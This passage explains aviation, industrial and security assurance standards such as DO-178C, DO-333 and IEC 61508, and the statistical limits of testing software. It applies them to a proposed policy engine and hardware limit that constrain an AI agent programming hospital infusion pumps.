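The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the possible failures of an airplane's systems into five classes by their worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the highest acceptable probability for each class. A separate standard, DO-178C, gives each software component a level from A to E, depending on what a fault in it could do to the aircraft, and lists objectives that developers must meet. They must meet some of these "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. The numbers of objectives come from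 Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

| Severity | Worst effect on people aboard | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
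| Minor | Discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, because level C adds checks of the detailed design and the source code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of them require independence, so its extra assurance comes mainly from having different people check the work.

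The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the 10⁻⁹ figure from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition may occur at most once in a billion hours.

The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe, and it treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. If two policy engines ran the same mistaken policy, their failures would therefore count as one.

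On aviation's severity scale, a pump failure that killed one patient would be hazardous, not catastrophic. But a hospital's policy engine applies the same rules to every pump, so one mistake could be catastrophic, killing several patients before anybody noticed.

### Why software levels carry no failure rate

The probabilities in the table apply to functions of the airplane, such as warning the crew of a stall, not to the software that helps perform them. Engineers can estimate how often hardware parts wear out, but a software fault is a development mistake that is present from the first day. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Developing software to Level A therefore does not show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

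The FAA accepts that developers can find the mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. A complex system has too many states for that, so developers use development assurance, a planned series of reviews, analyses and tests meant to find and correct mistakes. The more severe the possible harm, the more rigorous this process has to be.

Even completely successful verification shows only that the software does what its requirements specify. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. They observed that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, and that its reasons for inferring safety from the objectives are hard to discern.

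The accident record fits this analysis. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that, since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, no death had been attributed to avionics software that implemented its requirements wrongly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software behaved as specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. In terms of the five claims, the program was correct, but its requirements were unsafe and the facts it relied on were false.

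### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace many tests with proofs. This could save a lot of work, since Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities.

Developers who rely on tests also have to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four activities. For the pump engine, they would be:

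- Cover each requirement. The developers prove it for all inputs and justify every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can return.
- Check that the requirements are complete. They must specify a decision for every possible request. Requirements that covered only adult patients would fail this check.
- Check the data flow. Each output may depend only on the inputs that the design allows. A decision that changed with the patient's name would fail.
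- Look for extraneous code. A person reviews the program for parts that no requirement calls for.

DO-333 accepts only sound analyses. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, developers must still test the program on the real hardware and show that what they proved about the source code remains true of the compiled program. AdaCore, which sells proof tools, suggests running the integration tests with and without run-time checks of the proved properties and comparing the results. This comparison provides much weaker evidence than seL4's proof of its binary.

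People still have to judge whether the formal requirements match what was intended. Brown, Delseny and colleagues worked on a draft of DO-333, which they describe in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. The draft required a review or analysis to show that each formal statement is a conservative version of the written requirement. They also note that proving every requirement does not guarantee that none was forgotten.

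Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests for parts of the software on the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer writes each detailed requirement as conditions on the inputs and outputs of a C function, and a tool then tries to prove that the function meets them. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, one of them an Airbus engineer, report that proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, especially when the software changes. Airbus still tests the high-level requirements, because they are written in ordinary language.

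Dassault has experimented with proof for the flight-control software of its Falcon jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Its engineers checked a few hundred assertions, mostly that values stay within certain ranges. Automatic analysis proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. These units are about ten times as long as Cedar's Rust evaluator and authorizer, so a policy engine's size need not prevent this kind of proof. However, range limits are much simpler properties than full agreement with a specification.

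### When a verification tool needs its own evidence

A faulty proof tool can approve a faulty program. DO-178C therefore requires developers to qualify a tool, meaning to provide evidence about the tool itself, if it automates or replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5. Rapita Systems sets out how it depends on what a fault in the tool could do and on the level of the software:

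| Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Example from policy engines | For level A software | For level D software |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds an error to the running software | The IAM team's compiler from Dafny to Java | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| It misses an error, and its result also justifies skipping other work | A policy analyser whose approval replaces a separate review | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It only misses an error | A program that compares two engines' answers | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

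The last two rows differ in how developers use the tool. As Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools*, the stricter rule applies if they use its output to reduce a process other than the one it automates.

Qualification also applies to one project at a time. AdaCore explains that a vendor can properly call a tool "qualifiable" but not "qualified", because another project may use it differently. NASA noted that developers had rarely qualified formal methods tools, and between 2014 and 2016 it paid for simulated qualifications of two such tools to see whether qualifying them was feasible.

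Under the rule, a large SMT solver does not need to be qualified if it writes out a proof and a small, qualified checker verifies it. VeriPhy's separate checker for KeYmaera X proofs would suit this approach.

### IEC 61508 and Common Criteria

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a band of dangerous failures per hour for safety functions that operate often or continuously. The table also shows how strongly the standard recommends formal methods for specifying software requirements, and the number of failure-free hours given as evidence for existing software in one of its annexes, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor.

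| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Formal methods | Failure-free hours, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No recommendation | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Recommended | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Recommended | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Highly recommended | 3 billion |

These hours are for the strict end of each band, and the other end needs a tenth as many. As in aviation, the bands apply to a whole safety function. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic failures and controls them mainly by recommending stricter development techniques at higher levels. The annex that lists the failure-free hours is informative, so following it is optional.

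A recommendation to use "formal methods" is loose, because an engineer could write the requirements in logic, prove nothing about them, and claim to have complied. The International Electrotechnical Commission has since published a specification on using mathematical techniques to establish exact properties of software, which the British Standards Institution issued as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024). Naming an exact property gives an assessor something definite to check. For a policy engine, the property could be that a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit.

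Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, has seven assurance levels. At the highest, EAL7, developers must provide a formal specification, a formal design and a proof that the two agree. They do not have to prove anything about the code, so seL4's proofs go further by covering it.

### Three billion hours without a failure

The rule used earlier for the IAM engine also applies to hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the probability of *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*pn*). For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this has to be at most 0.05:

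*n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

For *p* = 10⁻⁹, the test would take about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 34 years.

A policy engine makes many decisions in an hour, so the limit for each decision is much stricter. Suppose that an engine makes 1,000 decisions an hour and may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the most lenient rate in SIL 3. If every wrong permit is dangerous, the limit per decision is:

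10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻¹⁰

This allows one wrong permit in 10 billion decisions. To demonstrate it, testers would need about 30 billion representative decisions without a wrong permit.

Cedar's Lean model takes up to 5 microseconds per request, so it could process 30 billion test requests in about 42 hours on one processor core. The model also provides the right answers for checking the engine's correctness, but only a person can judge whether a decision matches the policy's intent. A pharmacist who judged one request a minute without stopping would need 57,000 years to judge them all.

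Daniels and Tudor add that testers have to start again after any failure, even if they fix the fault, and usually after any change to the software. If a policy engine had monthly releases, testers would have to produce the same evidence again for each one.

### Why random tests are not representative

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble future use and that the probability of failure stays the same. Daniels and Tudor give several examples in which that probability changes. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would reveal neither fault. An engine for temporal policies is especially prone to such faults because its decisions depend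 on clocks and stored history.

Random inputs can also miss rare values, such as those that cause the overflow in the first Cedar dose rule. After a past dose of 64 mg, only 64 of the roughly 9 quintillion positive amounts that Cedar can represent cause it, so 30 billion random amounts would almost certainly miss them all. A tester who deliberately tried the largest number would find the fault at once, but tests chosen this way cannot show how often the fault would occur in use.

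Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor criticize, defend the use of statistics for software failures. They agree that a program always fails in the same way under exactly the same circumstances, but they treat failures as random because nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. This is reasonable if the inputs come from a stable source, as a hospital's routine program changes might, but it does not work for an AI agent whose inputs an attacker can choose. Replacing the agent's language model could also change the mix of requests and make the old test results unrepresentative.

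Running several engines and taking a majority vote helps less than one might expect. If three engines each made a wrong decision once in 100,000 requests, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong only about three times in 10 billion. But in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, independently written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a vote among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9. With that improvement, the three engines would still be wrong about once in a million requests.

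### What a proof adds

A proof can rule out faults that tests miss, such as the overflow in the dose rule, however rarely they would occur.

However, a proof gives no failure rate. The proven property always holds if all the proof's assumptions are true, but the proof guarantees nothing about the running system if one is false, and nobody has good statistics on how often engineers overlook a false assumption. For hardware, engineers can estimate how often a memory fault will turn a deny into a permit, and they can add redundant processors to make this rarer. A safety argument for a policy engine therefore has to combine a calculated failure rate for the hardware, proofs about the software, and human judgment about the assumptions.

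### Rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no numerical failure rates and does not require formal proof. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

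Other recent documents are voluntary or unfinished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, is the most relevant to policy engines because it discusses using a supervision function to keep an AI system within safe limits. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation.

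None of these documents sets assurance levels for policy engines, though some engines may not need new levels. An engine on an aircraft would be ordinary software with written requirements, so DO-178C could apply to it even if no standard covered the language model whose actions it checks. Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304, with three classes based on the injury a fault could cause. A safeguard outside the software, such as a hardware limit, can lower the class.

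### A proposal for the infusion pump

The evidence levels below are a proposal derived from these standards. No regulator has adopted them, and like the rest of the pump example they have no clinical authority. They cover three ways for the invented hospital to use its agent:

- Advice only: the agent suggests a program, and a nurse decides whether to enter it by hand.
- Hardware limit: the agent can change the program, but a separate circuit in the pump limits delivery to 10 mg per hour and 100 mg in any 24 hours. No software can change this circuit.
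- Unrestricted: the agent can set anything the pump can deliver.

| Claim | Advice only | Changes within a hardware limit | Unrestricted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine correctness | An established engine, and tests of every rule | A proved model, and daily differential tests of the running code | A proof about the production code, and evidence for the compiler, parser and hardware |
| Policy correctness | Automatic checks for errors, and tests at each limit | A solver's proof of the dose property for every request, repeated after each change | The same, with a verified analyser and an independently checked result |
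| Intent | A pharmacist reviews the rules | A second clinician also judges cases near each limit and a random sample of requests | A separate team derives the requirements from clinical evidence and resolves every difference |
| Complete mediation | The agent has no access to the pump | The pump accepts only commands signed by the gateway, and testers look for other routes | The same, with the gateway on a verified kernel and a review of every route |
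| True facts and effects | The nurse checks the patient and the record | The engine denies requests with missing data, and the pump reports what it delivers | Two independent sources for critical facts, a monitor of actual delivery, and a safe fallback for each drug |

Independent checking should also increase with potential harm, as it does in DO-178C. For advice, whoever wrote a rule can run the tests. For changes within a hardware limit, someone else should review the property the solver proves. For unrestricted changes, a separate team should check the evidence for all five claims.

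The low requirements for advice depend on nurses noticing bad suggestions. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on a crew's response only if they verify that the crew will recognize the problem and can act in time. It does not consider calculating the probability of a crew error feasible. The hospital could put wrong suggestions into a training simulator and see whether nurses reject them. If nurses often accept them, the agent is effectively programming the pump, and the hospital should require the evidence for one of the other two uses.

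The hardware limit protects patients only from the dangers it measures. It cannot detect an allergy, or kidney disease that may require a lower dose. A nurse could continue to choose the drug and check for allergies. If the agent chose the drug, the allergy rule and the engine that evaluates it would both need the evidence required for unrestricted changes.

The hospital also needs to know that enforcement is still switched on. An engine left in log-only mode has what the FAA calls a latent failure, one that goes undetected when it occurs. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring. If designers cannot eliminate a latent failure, one method the FAA accepts is to limit the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed to at most 1/1,000. If a gateway stopped blocking once in 10,000 hours on average, the hospital would have to check it at least every 10 hours to meet that limit.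 It could do so by sending a forbidden program to a test pump and raising an alarm if the program got through.

Unrestricted changes require the evidence in the table, but that evidence is not enough. One mistaken rule could harm patients on many pumps, so under the FAA's rule on single failures the hospital could not rely on the engine alone, however thorough the proof. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA similarly does not accept development assurance as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. The hospital would need a second safeguard that does not share the engine's policy or patient data. A hardware limit is the simplest choice wherever a fixed limit makes clinical sense. If a drug's safe dose varies too much for a fixed limit, the hospital should restrict the agent to giving advice until it has another independent safeguard.

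A wrong denial can also harm a patient who urgently needs more of a drug. The FAA counts both malfunction and loss of function as failures. Wherever the agent can change the pump's program, nurses therefore need a way to override the policy engine, such as a control panel on the pump that no networked software can operate.
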